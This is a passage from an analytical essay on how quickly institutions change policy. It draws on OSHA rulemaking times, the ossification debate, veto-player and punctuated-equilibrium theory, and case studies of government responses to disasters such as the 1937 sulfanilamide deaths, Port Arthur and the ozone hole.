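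If OSHA had carried out a survey and a panel for ergonomics, one after the other, they would account for 20 of the 91 months. That would leave almost six years for analysis, meetings, White House review of the draft and periods when little happened. Nobody can say exactly how much time each of these took. In a 2009 review of rulemaking, GAO found that agencies had little data on the time or staff hours each requirement used.

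White House review probably takes up a small part of the time needed to make a rule. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* estimates that formal review accounts for about 6 per cent of the time for economically significant rules, or less than two months for a rule that takes two and a half years. The estimate leaves out informal discussions before the review and any extra work agencies do to prepare for it.

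In the 12 months after the proposal, OSHA had to collect public comments, hold hearings, revise the text and send it back to the White House. A judge presides over the hearings and may let the parties cross-examine witnesses. These steps take an average of 39 months. OSHA finished them in a year by assigning nearly 50 full-time staff to the standard, along with half its economists and seven or eight lawyers. A typical standard gets about five people. Officials told GAO that the effort drew attention away from several other standards.

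A major rule normally cannot take effect for another 60 days, and opponents of an OSHA standard have the same period to challenge it in court. Congress cancelled OSHA's ergonomics standard by joint resolution after more than eight years of work on it.

OSHA's construction standards show more clearly how long rules can wait for an agency's attention. OSHA started work on rules for stairways, fall protection and scaffolds on the same day in July 1977, and proposed all three on the same day in November 1986. It finished the stairway rule in 1990, the fall protection rule in 1994 and the scaffold rule in 1996. Any extra difficulty in regulating scaffolds probably doesn't account for the six years between the first and last rules. Revae Moran of GAO gave a simpler explanation in Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012): OSHA sometimes begins work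 on a set of rules and then sets it aside for years while it deals with other issues.

### Has added procedure clogged the system?

Many American legal scholars believe that courts, Congress and the White House have imposed so many requirements on agencies since the 1960s and 1970s that the agencies can no longer write necessary rules in a reasonable time. They call this ossification. OSHA officials make a similar complaint, especially about the detailed evidence that courts demand from them.

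*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compares rules that the Interior Department proposed in 1950–1975 with those it proposed in 1976–1990. The department regulates mining, national parks and endangered species, among other things. It issued over 50 per cent more rules per year in the second period than in the first, and the share of proposals it completed was 88 per cent, compared with 89 per cent before.

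But the department did become slower. In the earlier period it finished about 80 per cent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, and in the later period only about 40 per cent. The share finished within a year fell from about 90 to 65 per cent. The Yackees still judged the evidence for ossification to be fairly weak, because the department completed the vast majority of rules within two years. They chose that standard because a leading supporter of the thesis had described one to two years as the usual time at another agency in the 1960s.

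Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected that the Yackees had tested the wrong rules. He accepted that agencies can handle uncontroversial matters quickly, and saw ossification only in the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes. He also argued that the Yackees started timing too late, because courts insist on such thorough proposals that agencies do most of the work before publishing one. In a study of 90 EPA rulemakings that he cited, the agency spent an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. He thought 1975 was a poor dividing line, since courts were already imposing heavy demands before then and the Supreme Court removed some of them in 1973 and 1978.

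The objection about when the clock starts is strong, and OSHA's 54 months before a proposal support it. But Pierce also uses the EPA figures to suggest that most of the Interior rules really took six to eight years. Pierce says most rules are uncontroversial, so there is little reason to expect them to need as much preparation as EPA's limits on toxic air pollution.

Cato's median of 401 days partly addresses Pierce's point, because it covers only economically significant rules and counts from when they enter the agenda, usually well before they are proposed. But some rules that cost $100 million, including many changes to Medicare payments, meet little opposition, and agencies sometimes begin work on a rule before listing it. Pierce may have in mind the 11 per cent of rules that took more than five years.

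Slow rules often have to meet many requirements, but this doesn't prove that the requirements slowed them down. *In Search of Slowness*, by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes a study by the Yackees of 14,495 rules that federal agencies began between 1988 and 2006. Rules that went through White House review tended to finish sooner than other rules, even after the Yackees accounted for budgets and deadlines. They suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules they know the White House will examine. Review seemed to delay only a minority of rules that had already stalled for other reasons.

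Many American states have the same requirements. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and concluded that the agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly. Agency leaders may overestimate their own speed, so measurements based on actual dates would be more convincing.

Together, the studies make it unlikely that procedural requirements have seriously slowed rulemaking in general. But they may well have done so for the minority of rules that are contested, where opponents are ready to sue and can challenge how the agency met each requirement. OSHA's fastest standard set or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants in 15 months, but a court struck it down because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. Officials told GAO that the decision discouraged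 them from combining standards again.

### Orders from Congress and rules in a hurry

Haeder and Yackee (2022), in *Handmaidens of the Legislature?*, matched nearly 350 statutes from four decades with thousands of regulations that followed. They found that agencies tended to act quickly when a statute expressly ordered them to write a rule. When a statute left them more discretion, the timing depended more on their internal concerns, and some agencies never acted.

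OSHA's record fits this finding. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of its 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 months for the other 49. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of deadlines, because Congress also let OSHA skip some of the usual procedure for at least three of the nine.

A president's priorities can also speed up rulemaking. Congress passed large reforms of banking and health insurance in 2010, and by the end of 2012 the Obama administration had issued 61 major rules under them. The 2012 election gave the administration a reason to hurry. Cato Institute analysts concluded that regulators can move quickly when they want to, but warned that hurried rules tend to be more poorly analyzed.

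The last step, publishing a rule after the White House approves it, varies most in speed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies published regulations within hours of approval, according to an earlier article from the Cato Institute. In a sample of 491 major rules from 2004 to 2014, publication took almost 17 days on average, and nearly 46 days at the EPA. No complicated work remains at that point, so most of the difference is waiting, and some of the waiting may be deliberate. In 2014 a senator accused the EPA of holding back a proposal on power plants for 66 days to avoid a vote in Congress before the elections.

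The 2001 example shows how quickly an agency can publish a finished rule, but not that anyone can study a problem, draft a rule and consult the people it affects within hours.

### How much of the time is thinking?

No study has measured how much of the delay comes from difficult questions, how much from procedure and how much from politics. But the staffing of OSHA's standards allows a rough estimate. If five people worked full time on a standard for the average 93 months, they would do 465 person-months of work. A team of 50 could do the same work in a little over nine months if it could divide the work perfectly.

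In practice it could not, because hearings have to follow the proposal and the waiting period has to follow the final rule. With those steps included, a fully staffed OSHA might need one to two years for an ordinary standard, compared with the actual time of nearly eight. The shortest possible sequence of work therefore takes up perhaps a quarter of the time at most. The true share could be lower, since staff probably did not work on each standard continuously.

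OSHA spends part of the remaining time finding out what happens in workplaces. The federal mine safety agency inspects every mine at least twice a year, so it already knows much of what OSHA has to learn through voluntary visits. Better records would let OSHA gather this information faster.

Much of the remaining time at OSHA seems to go to queueing and changes of priority. The agency's political heads typically stay for about three years, less than half the time an average standard takes to develop, and new heads tend to bring new priorities. A shortage of trained staff limits how many standards OSHA can develop at once, though the government could raise that limit by hiring more people. The EU's ten-year dispute over company boards suggests that more staff would help much less with conflict, because the governments had a text and still did not agree on it.

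These long waits also count against the view that institutions always act quickly once a harm is visible, because the delay came after the harm was recognised. OSHA had recognised the danger of cranes by July 2002, when it publicly began work on a safety rule, but it didn't issue the rule until August 2010. Several cranes toppled and people died during those eight years.

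## Why do policies stay fixed for years and then change abruptly?

A policy can stay the same for years because several people have to agree to change it and others have made plans that depend on it. Pressure for change often grows in the meantime, so the reform can be large and quick when these obstacles give way. An institution's average speed of change is therefore weak evidence of how fast it could change.

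Social Security, the American public pension system, barely changed between 1939 and 1950, then expanded sharply. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) describes how Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for a bigger system, advisory commissions recommended one, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills on Social Security in 1941 alone. Expansion would also have helped to pay for the war, because new members would have contributed for years before drawing a pension. But Congress made only two small changes, one for certain seamen and one for the survivors of servicemen killed in the war. Then, in August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 per cent and covered many more people. Real spending on the programme, which had grown by 3 per cent the year before, grew by 25 per cent the next year and 37 per cent the year after.

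Calls for reform began right after the 1939 law, and committees in both chambers held hearings on it, so lack of time to think is a poor explanation for the delay.

### People who can say no

A veto player is a person or body who must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the idea to compare countries that political scientists had sorted into types, such as presidential and parliamentary. Some veto players, such as the American president and the two chambers of Congress, get their power from a constitution. Others are parties whose votes keep a coalition in office. A British-style government with a single-party majority has only one veto player.

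Suppose three coalition parties want to spend 5, 7 and 9 billion on flood defences, and each prefers any sum closer to its own figure. Spending is now 6 billion. The first party blocks every increase and the other two block every cut, so spending stays at 6 billion, which none of them wants. Any other level between 5 and 9 billion would be stuck in the same way. Adding a fourth party that wanted 8 billion would make no difference, but adding one that wanted 2 billion would widen the deadlock to everything between 2 and 9 billion. Deadlock therefore depends on how far apart the parties are as well as how many there are.

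Tsebelis adds that change is also harder when each veto player is united. If a party's members disagree with each other, someone with a new proposal has more ways to build a majority within it.

If an election replaces the party that wanted 5 billion with one that wants 8, all three parties will want more than 6 billion. The most cautious of them, which wants 7, will accept anything up to 8. Spending can then rise by a third in one budget, even though nobody has learned anything new about floods. How long this kind of deadlock lasts depends little on how fast the parties can think. It can last for a decade, as the dispute over women on EU company boards did, or end in a week.

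### Why old rules get harder to replace

Even without a veto, a rule can become harder to replace because people have adapted to it, which political scientists call path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) reserves the term for cases in which each step in one direction makes another step the same way more likely, because switching keeps getting harder. A government can redesign a pension scheme fairly easily in its first year. Thirty years later, millions of workers have saved less because they expect the pension, and a new scheme has to account for them.

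Pierson illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 80 red balls and 20 black, adding one more black ball lowers the share of red only from 80 per cent to about 79. The early draws largely decide the result, so a second trial might end with a mostly black urn. Similarly, a country can settle on a rule partly by accident and keep it even though another would have worked better.

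The economic historian Douglass North used this kind of argument to explain why some economies stay poor. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes an example from a later book by Pierson, in which people who live under rules that reward piracy invest in becoming good pirates. Their ships and skills would be worth much less under better rules, so they have a reason to oppose reform.

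Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence because people in power can use their authority to tilt the rules further in their favour, and because voters find it hard to trace a bad result to the policy that caused it. *The future and its friends* adds that reform gets harder as a society grows older and richer, because its members have more to lose. It also predicts that once people see how much AI could change existing institutions, many will fight to keep them.

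American budgets offer some evidence that beneficiaries protect existing policies. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen found that programmes were more likely to grow suddenly than to shrink suddenly, and suggest that people with a stake in a programme may be able to slow cuts. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, mention other possible reasons, including long-term spending commitments and officials who become attached to a programme as an end in itself. Either would sustain spending after a problem had eased, even if nobody lobbied for it.

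### Slowness by design

Some delay is intentional. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the framers of the American constitution wanted the government to respond only when public pressure passed a certain level. They divided power between bodies that voters choose in different ways and at different times, so that a brief surge of feeling would rarely win over all of them.

A law binds people who voted against it, and Jones and colleagues think this is a good reason to require broad agreement before a major change. They also point out that a government that reacted to every new piece of information could not plan ahead. No one else could either. A company deciding whether to build a power station needs some confidence that the rules will still apply when the station opens.

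*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the usual view that countries with more veto players are better at keeping to a policy but worse at adapting it when conditions change. A government that can quickly replace a bad rule can also break its promises more easily.

When a procedure is slow by design, legislators can often speed it up, as the EU's institutions do for urgent laws. Its normal length reflects how much caution people wanted, and may far exceed the minimum time they need.

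### How friction produces sudden change

Vetoes, habits and deliberate safeguards all hold policy in place. In the early 1990s, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that these obstacles also make change more abrupt when it comes. They called the pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long stable periods separated by short bursts of change.

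Their explanation starts with attention. Officials can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they follow a handful of indicators and ignore most of the rest. A problem can get steadily worse without any response because nobody in government is watching it. Once they do notice, they still have to agree on what to do, and that takes bargaining, votes and favours. Jones and colleagues express this second obstacle as

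R = βS − C,

where S is the strength of the signal that something is wrong, β is the benefit of acting on each unit of signal, C is the cost of reaching agreement and R is the response. If β is 0.5 and C is 3, a signal of 6 only just covers the cost, and anything weaker gets no response at all.

The equation explains delay. For a jump to occur, unanswered signals must also add up, a process Baumgartner and Jones compare to an earthquake. Friction holds two tectonic plates together while forces below push them in different directions. Small tremors release a little of the strain, but most of it builds up until the plates slip. The size of a big earthquake depends much more on years of stored strain than on the last small push. In politics, the stored strain is a backlog of unmet demands. When officials finally act, they try to catch up on that backlog, and they may set up a new programme or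 even a new agency.

### What budget changes look like

Nobody can directly measure the pressure on a policy, but if the theory is right, annual policy changes should include a great many tiny ones, a few enormous ones and surprisingly few in between. Statisticians can detect this pattern with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power makes extreme values count heavily.

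A high kurtosis means that a few very large changes account for most of the movement while nearly everything else stays the same. Suppose a government has 100 spending programmes. If half of them grow by 7 per cent in a year and half shrink by 7 per cent, the kurtosis of the changes is 1. If instead 98 stay the same, one grows by 50 per cent and one shrinks by 50 per cent, the variance is almost the same but the kurtosis is 50. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

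Jones and colleagues calculated kurtosis from more than 300,000 observations of American politics and share prices, most of them from the twentieth century. They expected kurtosis to be lowest where people can act separately, as voters and investors do, and highest where many people have to agree.

| Change measured | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Votes in House elections | 3.7 |
| Votes in presidential elections | 5.9 |
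| Daily share prices | 7.6 |
| Presidential executive orders, by topic | 9.8 |
| *New York Times* political stories, by topic | 10.2 |
| Laws passed, by topic | 23.8 |
| Senate hearings, by topic | 28.4 |
| House hearings, by topic | 29.3 |
| Total federal spending | 59.6 |
| Federal budget authority, by category | 85.3 |

The ranking broadly fits the theory. An executive order needs only the president's signature, and the kurtosis of executive orders is much lower than that of laws. Hearings are an exception, ranking above laws even though arranging a hearing is easier than passing a law. However, kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values, and when the researchers fitted curves to the whole distributions, laws were more prone to large changes than hearings.

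Baumgartner and colleagues later examined 32 sets of figures from the United States, Denmark and Belgium, and none followed a normal distribution. They also used a more stable measure called L-kurtosis, on which a normal distribution scores about 0.12. On this measure, the evidence for friction is strong for budgets and weak for American lawmaking. The two American budget series score 0.48 and 0.54. The theory predicts that lawmaking will score higher than elections and news, but in the United States the figures for elections and news average 0.26, and so do those for bills, hearings, orders and laws. In Denmark and Belgium, lawmaking scores slightly higher than elections and news.

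The comparison between countries also suggests that formal vetoes are only part of the explanation. The United States has two powerful chambers and a separately elected president, while Denmark has a single chamber, yet their budgets have similar L-kurtosis. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil* (Rey, Epp and Baumgartner, 2015) found that budget kurtosis fell modestly after Brazil moved from dictatorship to democracy, even though a dictator presumably has fewer people to persuade. The paper's proposed explanation is that democratic governments are better at gathering and using information, and so may notice problems while they are still small.

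This part of the theory comes closest to the hard-cap claim, because it makes limited human attention a cause of slow policy in every country. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, conclude that the general pattern probably comes from how people and organisations process information, while its strength depends on each country's institutions. If so, limited attention leads governments to neglect most issues and occasionally deal with one very fast, which is hard to describe as a fixed maximum speed.

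Other explanations could also fit the figures. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that fads can produce the same pattern, because people who copy one another all move at once. American states adopted workmen's compensation in a rush after decades of inaction, which may have happened because pressure for change had built up, because states imitated the first few adopters, or both. Combining steady programmes with volatile ones also raises kurtosis, even if no single programme goes through long stability followed by sudden change. Some claims about the exact shape of the curves may also be wrong. According to PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*, Bryan Jones himself co-wrote a warning in 2020 about a popular graphical test for such patterns.

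More fundamentally, kurtosis ignores the order of events, so shuffling the annual changes at random would not alter the result. It can show that big changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, but not that pressure built up before each of them. For that, researchers need histories of particular policies, such as Social Security in the 1940s.

### Waiting for six units of pressure

A simple model shows how the same institution can act slowly at some times and quickly at others. Suppose pressure on a policy starts at zero and moves by one unit a month, up if the latest news favours a stricter rule and down if it favours a looser one. Parliament changes the policy when the pressure reaches 6 or −6.

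If the news is random, the policy takes 36 months to change on average. Each month, the pressure moves from its current level x to x + 1 or x − 1 with equal probability. The average of (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² is x² + 1, so the square of the pressure grows by one a month on average. The policy changes when the square reaches 36, which takes an average of 36 months.

The wait is only 6 months if all the news points the same way, and about 12 if three-quarters of it does. Parliament has the same members and procedures in every case, and only the consistency of the news differs.

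Even with random news, about 3 per cent of policies change after six months, because six signals happen to agree. If nine out of ten policies get random news and the tenth gets news that all points the same way, the average wait across the ten is 33 months. That is more than five times the six months this parliament needs when it acts as fast as it can.

Raising the threshold from 6 to 12, perhaps by adding a veto player, increases the wait from 36 months to 144 when the news is random, but only from 6 months to 12 when it all points the same way. Extra safeguards can therefore delay routine adjustment much more than urgent reform.

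The model is a simplification in which every signal has the same strength, pressure never fades and the threshold stays fixed. In reality, a single shocking event might add six units at once, and people lose interest in a problem or get used to it. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that thresholds also shift with whatever else is going on. During the "war on terror", related policies reached the American agenda more easily, but a war or an economic crisis can also push everything else off it. A problem may therefore get a quick response one year and none the next, even if it is equally serious in both.

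The model also assumes that a new policy takes no time to write or put into practice. A supporter of the hard-cap claim can fairly object that these are the steps that might have a minimum length. Estimating that minimum requires looking at the fastest cases, because an average also includes the months when nobody was working on the policy.

### Kingdon's short window

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on health and transport policy in Washington describes three largely independent processes, which he called streams. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) summarises them. In the first, attention turns to a problem, sometimes because of a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm. In the second, specialists develop, criticise and revise proposals, often for years. In the third, politicians gain both a motive and an opportunity to act, for instance after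 a change of government. Policy changes markedly only if all three come together during a brief window, before attention moves on.

A proposal usually has to exist before attention turns to the problem, because attention can shift in a day while a workable plan takes much longer to develop. Kingdon gave an important role to policy entrepreneurs, people who prepare a solution and then look for a problem to attach it to. He compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", since they can be ready for an opportunity but can seldom create one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that even a dramatic shift of attention won't change policy dramatically unless policymakers are also willing and able to solve the problem.

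The trading rule of 2010 fits this account. Regulators were able to act within weeks of the flash crash, probably in part because they only had to adapt an existing market-wide trading halt to individual shares. Social Security in the 1940s drew many proposals and, in some years, a lot of attention, but not enough votes in Congress.

Baumgartner and Jones disagree with Kingdon about how much preparation a big change requires. Kingdon thought specialists have to modify a new idea until it is acceptable to the people who already run the policy. Baumgartner and Jones think reformers can sometimes avoid this by taking the issue to officials less committed to the existing approach. A radical change may then need much less groundwork.

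Kingdon's account is easy to apply after the event but much harder to test. Almost any reform involves a problem, a proposal and some willing politicians, so a researcher can nearly always find a window once the law has passed. Cairney and Jones complain that someone can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or even a couple of chapters. A stricter test would identify windows as they opened and count how many closed without a new law.

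The account still matters for measuring how quickly governments respond to visible harm. If a law passes three weeks after a disaster but specialists had been working on it for eight years, the three weeks measure only the last step. Visible harm can still speed up change in such cases, because people can do the preparation before the harm occurs. But a harm nobody prepared for may get a much slower response, however visible it is, because the opportunity to act may pass before anyone has a workable plan.

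## How quickly have governments acted after visible disasters?

Governments can decide quickly after a visible disaster. Australia's governments agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles twelve days after a mass shooting in 1996. American regulators approved new trading rules five weeks after a market crash in 2010, and most rich countries adopted sweeping Covid-19 restrictions within the same two weeks of March 2020. In most of the famous cases, though, somebody had prepared much of the response years earlier, so the reform looks slower if the count starts from that preparation rather than from the disaster.

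The table shows how long governments took to act in six cases, measured both from the event that drew public attention and from an earlier starting point, usually a serious warning or a failed proposal. Choosing the earlier date takes some judgement, as it did for Ogburn.

| Response | Earlier starting point | Visible event | Decision | Lag from event | Lag from earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
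| US law requiring proof that drugs are safe | Bill in Congress, 1933 | Reports of poisonings, 11 October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | 8½ months | 5 years |
| US law requiring proof that drugs work | Senate hearings on drug prices, 1960 | Withdrawal of the sedative thalidomide in West Germany, November 1961 | October 1962 | 11 months | 2–3 years |
| Treaty to protect the ozone layer | Scientific warning, June 1974 | Report of the Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | 16 September 1987 | 28 months | 13 years |
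| Australian gun laws | Failed national conference, 1987 | Port Arthur shooting, 28 April 1996 | 10 May 1996 | 12 days | over 8 years |
| Trading halts for single shares | Growth of high-frequency trading, 2005 | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks | 5 years |
| COVID-19 restrictions in rich countries | China's report to the World Health Organization, 31 December 2019 | Declaration of a global emergency, end of January 2020 | Mid-March 2020 | 6 weeks | 11 weeks |

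These six cases show that governments can act quickly after a disaster, but not how often they do, because people remember these disasters partly for the rules that followed. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars of regulation commonly say that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. But anyone who starts from the statutes and looks back will miss the disasters that led to none.

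### Laws that were nearly ready

In 1937 American companies could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. That autumn a Tennessee firm sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a toxic chemical normally used as antifreeze. The first shipments went out in early September, according to the FDA, the agency that regulates American medicines. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that the medicine had killed several people. The association's laboratory identified the poison, and the association immediately issued a warning through newspapers and radio. The medicine killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

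President Roosevelt signed a new drug law eight and a half months after the reports from Tulsa, but its supporters had been working for it much longer. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers counted five years and one day from the introduction of the first bill in 1933 to the last step in Congress. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their disagreements, but Congress still wasn't acting, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981).

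Congress already had examples of harm. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, describes an exhibition of worthless or dangerous products that were legal, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". They included a radium tonic that slowly killed its users and an eyelash dye that permanently blinded at least one woman. These injuries were scattered across many products and years, whereas the liquid sulfanilamide killed 105 people in one autumn. The contrast suggests that the response depends on how concentrated a harm is in time, as well as on whether anyone can see it.

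The United States would probably have passed a new law even without the poisonings. Cavers saw little reason to doubt, at any point in the five years, that Congress would pass something, and the law's supporters were mainly fighting to keep its strong provisions. The deaths sped up the bill and also changed it. Most of the bill was old, but after the public outcry Congress reworked one of its most important parts in less than nine months, requiring manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

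Thalidomide, a sedative used widely in Europe and Australia in the late 1950s, caused thousands of severe birth defects. The United States escaped most of the harm because the FDA, which had the power to keep unproven drugs off the market, had not approved it. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, but the American public heard little about it until July 1962. Congress passed new drug amendments that October, eleven months after the withdrawal but only three months after the American publicity.

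Here too, legislators had begun work before the disaster, as a Senate subcommittee had been holding hearings on drug prices. The amendments required companies to show that a drug works. That requirement alone would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide worked as a sedative and the danger was its effect on unborn children. Congress used the alarm about thalidomide to pass a remedy for a different problem, much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do.

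### Twelve days in Australia

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with military-style semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. The prime minister, John Howard, said the next day that he would pursue stricter gun laws. On 10 May he announced that the national, state and territory governments had agreed to ban automatic and semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and to license gun owners nationwide (Howard 1996, *Press Conference Parliament House, Canberra*). The resolutions allowed exceptions only for military, police and other government purposes, and for certain licensed occupations, such as killing feral animals (Australasian Police Ministers' Council 1996, *Special Firearms Meeting*).

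Alpers and Ghazarian (2019), in *The 'perfect storm' of gun control*, found that police ministers had discussed gun control at 20 of their 29 conferences since 1980. Eleven earlier reviews and committees had supported measures broadly similar to those in the agreement. A national conference failed in 1987, the year of two mass shootings in Melbourne, because Queensland and Tasmania refused to join a national agreement. Barrie Unsworth, then premier of New South Wales, said that reform would take "a massacre in Tasmania".

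After the massacre, officials took the new laws directly from a document that a working party of the police ministers had already written. Daryl Smeaton, a civil servant who had been in the working party, spent a day and a half going through the options with colleagues. Howard later said that working out the response "takes you all of five minutes".

In the nine years before Port Arthur, Australian officials knew about the problem, and one review after another proposed much the same solution. But the constitution left gun laws to the states, so each state could refuse. Port Arthur made refusing much harder. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the public approved of Howard's plan, and he made it known that if the states refused, he would hold a referendum to take the power over firearms away from them.

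This case strongly supports the view that visible harm speeds up change, but not the idea that most of the delay comes from the time it takes to recognise a problem. The politicians had recognised the problem long before the shooting, which made it politically riskier for them to block a solution.

Australia's record also shows that looking only at disasters that led to reform can be misleading. Between 1987 and January 1996, at least 40 people were victims of nine multiple shootings, none of which produced a national agreement. The reform came 12 days after the Port Arthur shooting, but almost nine years after the first Melbourne shooting, in August 1987.

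The gun-law document and the American drug bill both went unused for years, so a finished plan isn't enough to bring about reform. It is harder to say whether a disaster alone is enough, because nearly all the reforms that followed these disasters had a plan.

### From the decision to the rule in practice

Each state and territory had to pass its own laws to put the agreement of 10 May into effect. Three weeks later some 60,000 people rallied against the agreement in Melbourne. Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory held out until late July. By January 1997 all eight state and territory governments had started buying back the banned guns, and by 1 October 1997, 17 months after the shooting, criminal penalties for owning one applied everywhere.

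In the main buyback, governments bought and destroyed 659,940 guns over about ten months, or roughly 2,200 a day. Much of the time between the decision and its full effect went into collecting and paying for the guns, and faster deliberation would hardly have shortened that work.

The law changed what people did with their guns, but researchers disagree about how many lives it saved. In the two decades after the reform, the risk of dying by gunshot fell by more than half, and Australia had no public mass shooting. But gun deaths had already been falling, and suicides and homicides without guns also fell. Alpers and Ghazarian quote a 2016 study in which Simon Chapman and colleagues concluded that nobody could determine whether the reforms had caused the change in gun deaths.

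The trading halts of 2010 took effect much sooner. The SEC, the American market regulator, called the exchanges' leaders together, and the exchanges then proposed the rules (SEC, 2010). The SEC could approve them with its existing powers, so Congress didn't need to act. The New York Stock Exchange began applying the rules to five companies' shares the morning after the approval and planned to cover the full list by the following Wednesday, according to the Washington Examiner's *SEC puts in new 'circuit breaker' rules* (2010).

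The SEC produced a stopgap five weeks after the flash crash, partly because it began with a limited pilot. The original rule paused trading in a share after its price had already moved. It covered the S&P 500 until September 2010, when the SEC extended it to the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies. The SEC took more than two years to approve a better, lasting replacement, which prevents trades in a share outside a set price range. It did so on 31 May 2012, as ThinkAdvisor reported in *SEC Approves Rules Related to 'Flash Crash'* (2012).

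These times are an upper limit on how long the later stages need to take. A rule for a few exchanges that have the staff and software to carry it out can go from the triggering event to daily use in about five weeks. A ban that required people across a country to hand in their property took 17 months. Both figures include bargaining and waiting, so the minimum in each case is lower. The difference between them is also evidence against a single maximum speed for institutions, because the two rules required very different amounts of practical work.

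### Did the ozone hole move the negotiators?

The ozone layer, a thin scattering of gas high in the atmosphere, absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation from the sun. In 1973 the scientists Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, suggested that chlorine at that height could destroy ozone for decades. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, in California, worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would carry chlorine there. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and many other products, and the chemicals would drift upwards intact until radiation broke them apart and released their chlorine.

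In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. On 16 September 1987 the main producing and consuming countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. It took effect on 1 January 1989, according to Wikipedia's *Ozone Layer Protection*.

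Accounts differ on whether the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says it did, which fits the order of events. But Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, described the treaty as preventive action based on theory, not on proven harm. He told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly that didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had found no clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live.

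Negotiators had a good reason to leave the ozone hole out of their case for the treaty. If they had relied on it and scientists had then found a natural cause, the treaty could have been at risk. The environmental-policy scholar Edward Parson concluded that all the records of the negotiations are consistent with negotiators not having considered the hole.

Grevsmühl and Briday (2023) argue in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* that the ozone hole still had an informal influence. NASA turned its satellite measurements into maps that showed an apparent hole over an entire continent, and the *New York Times* printed one in November 1985. Robert Watson of NASA, who led the international scientific assessment, showed such pictures to delegates. He later said they made an impression, especially on the Europeans, whose governments were the main opponents of controls. One delegate compared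 the situation to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it.

Both accounts could be true, because official records don't show what delegates privately thought. But the delegates gave their interviews after the hole had become famous and scientists had confirmed its cause, which may have made it seem more important in hindsight. Grevsmühl and Briday acknowledge that press coverage of ozone was fairly modest before the signing, and that nobody can measure the pressure it created.

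Before most people had heard of the ozone hole, governments had planned to complete a protocol within about two years of the Vienna Convention. They took two and a half. The discovery therefore can't have brought the treaty much ahead of schedule, though it may have persuaded some governments to accept stricter limits, or saved talks that would otherwise have failed.

Earlier developments had also made agreement easier. The United States had banned CFCs in non-essential spray cans by 1977, which led its industry to develop substitutes. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) credits an international network of scientists and officials with influencing the American government and DuPont, the largest producer.

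Governments' behaviour after March 1988 may be a better test of whether visible harm speeds up change. That month an international panel established that CFCs were destroying ozone over Antarctica and, to a smaller extent, over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. By March 1989 the twelve countries of the European Community, formerly the main opponents of controls, were planning a ban. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to phase out CFCs altogether. They reached this agreement little more than two years after the proof, whereas the first limits had come 13 years after the theory. Their existing treaty, which was designed for regular revision, also contributed to the faster response.

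A harm can be measurable for years and go unnoticed because the people measuring it don't expect it. This happened with the ozone hole. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites had been passing over it, but their computers automatically rejected ozone readings so far below what the models predicted. The British team at first hesitated to publish because its own figures seemed too extreme to be true.

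### Copying the neighbours in March 2020

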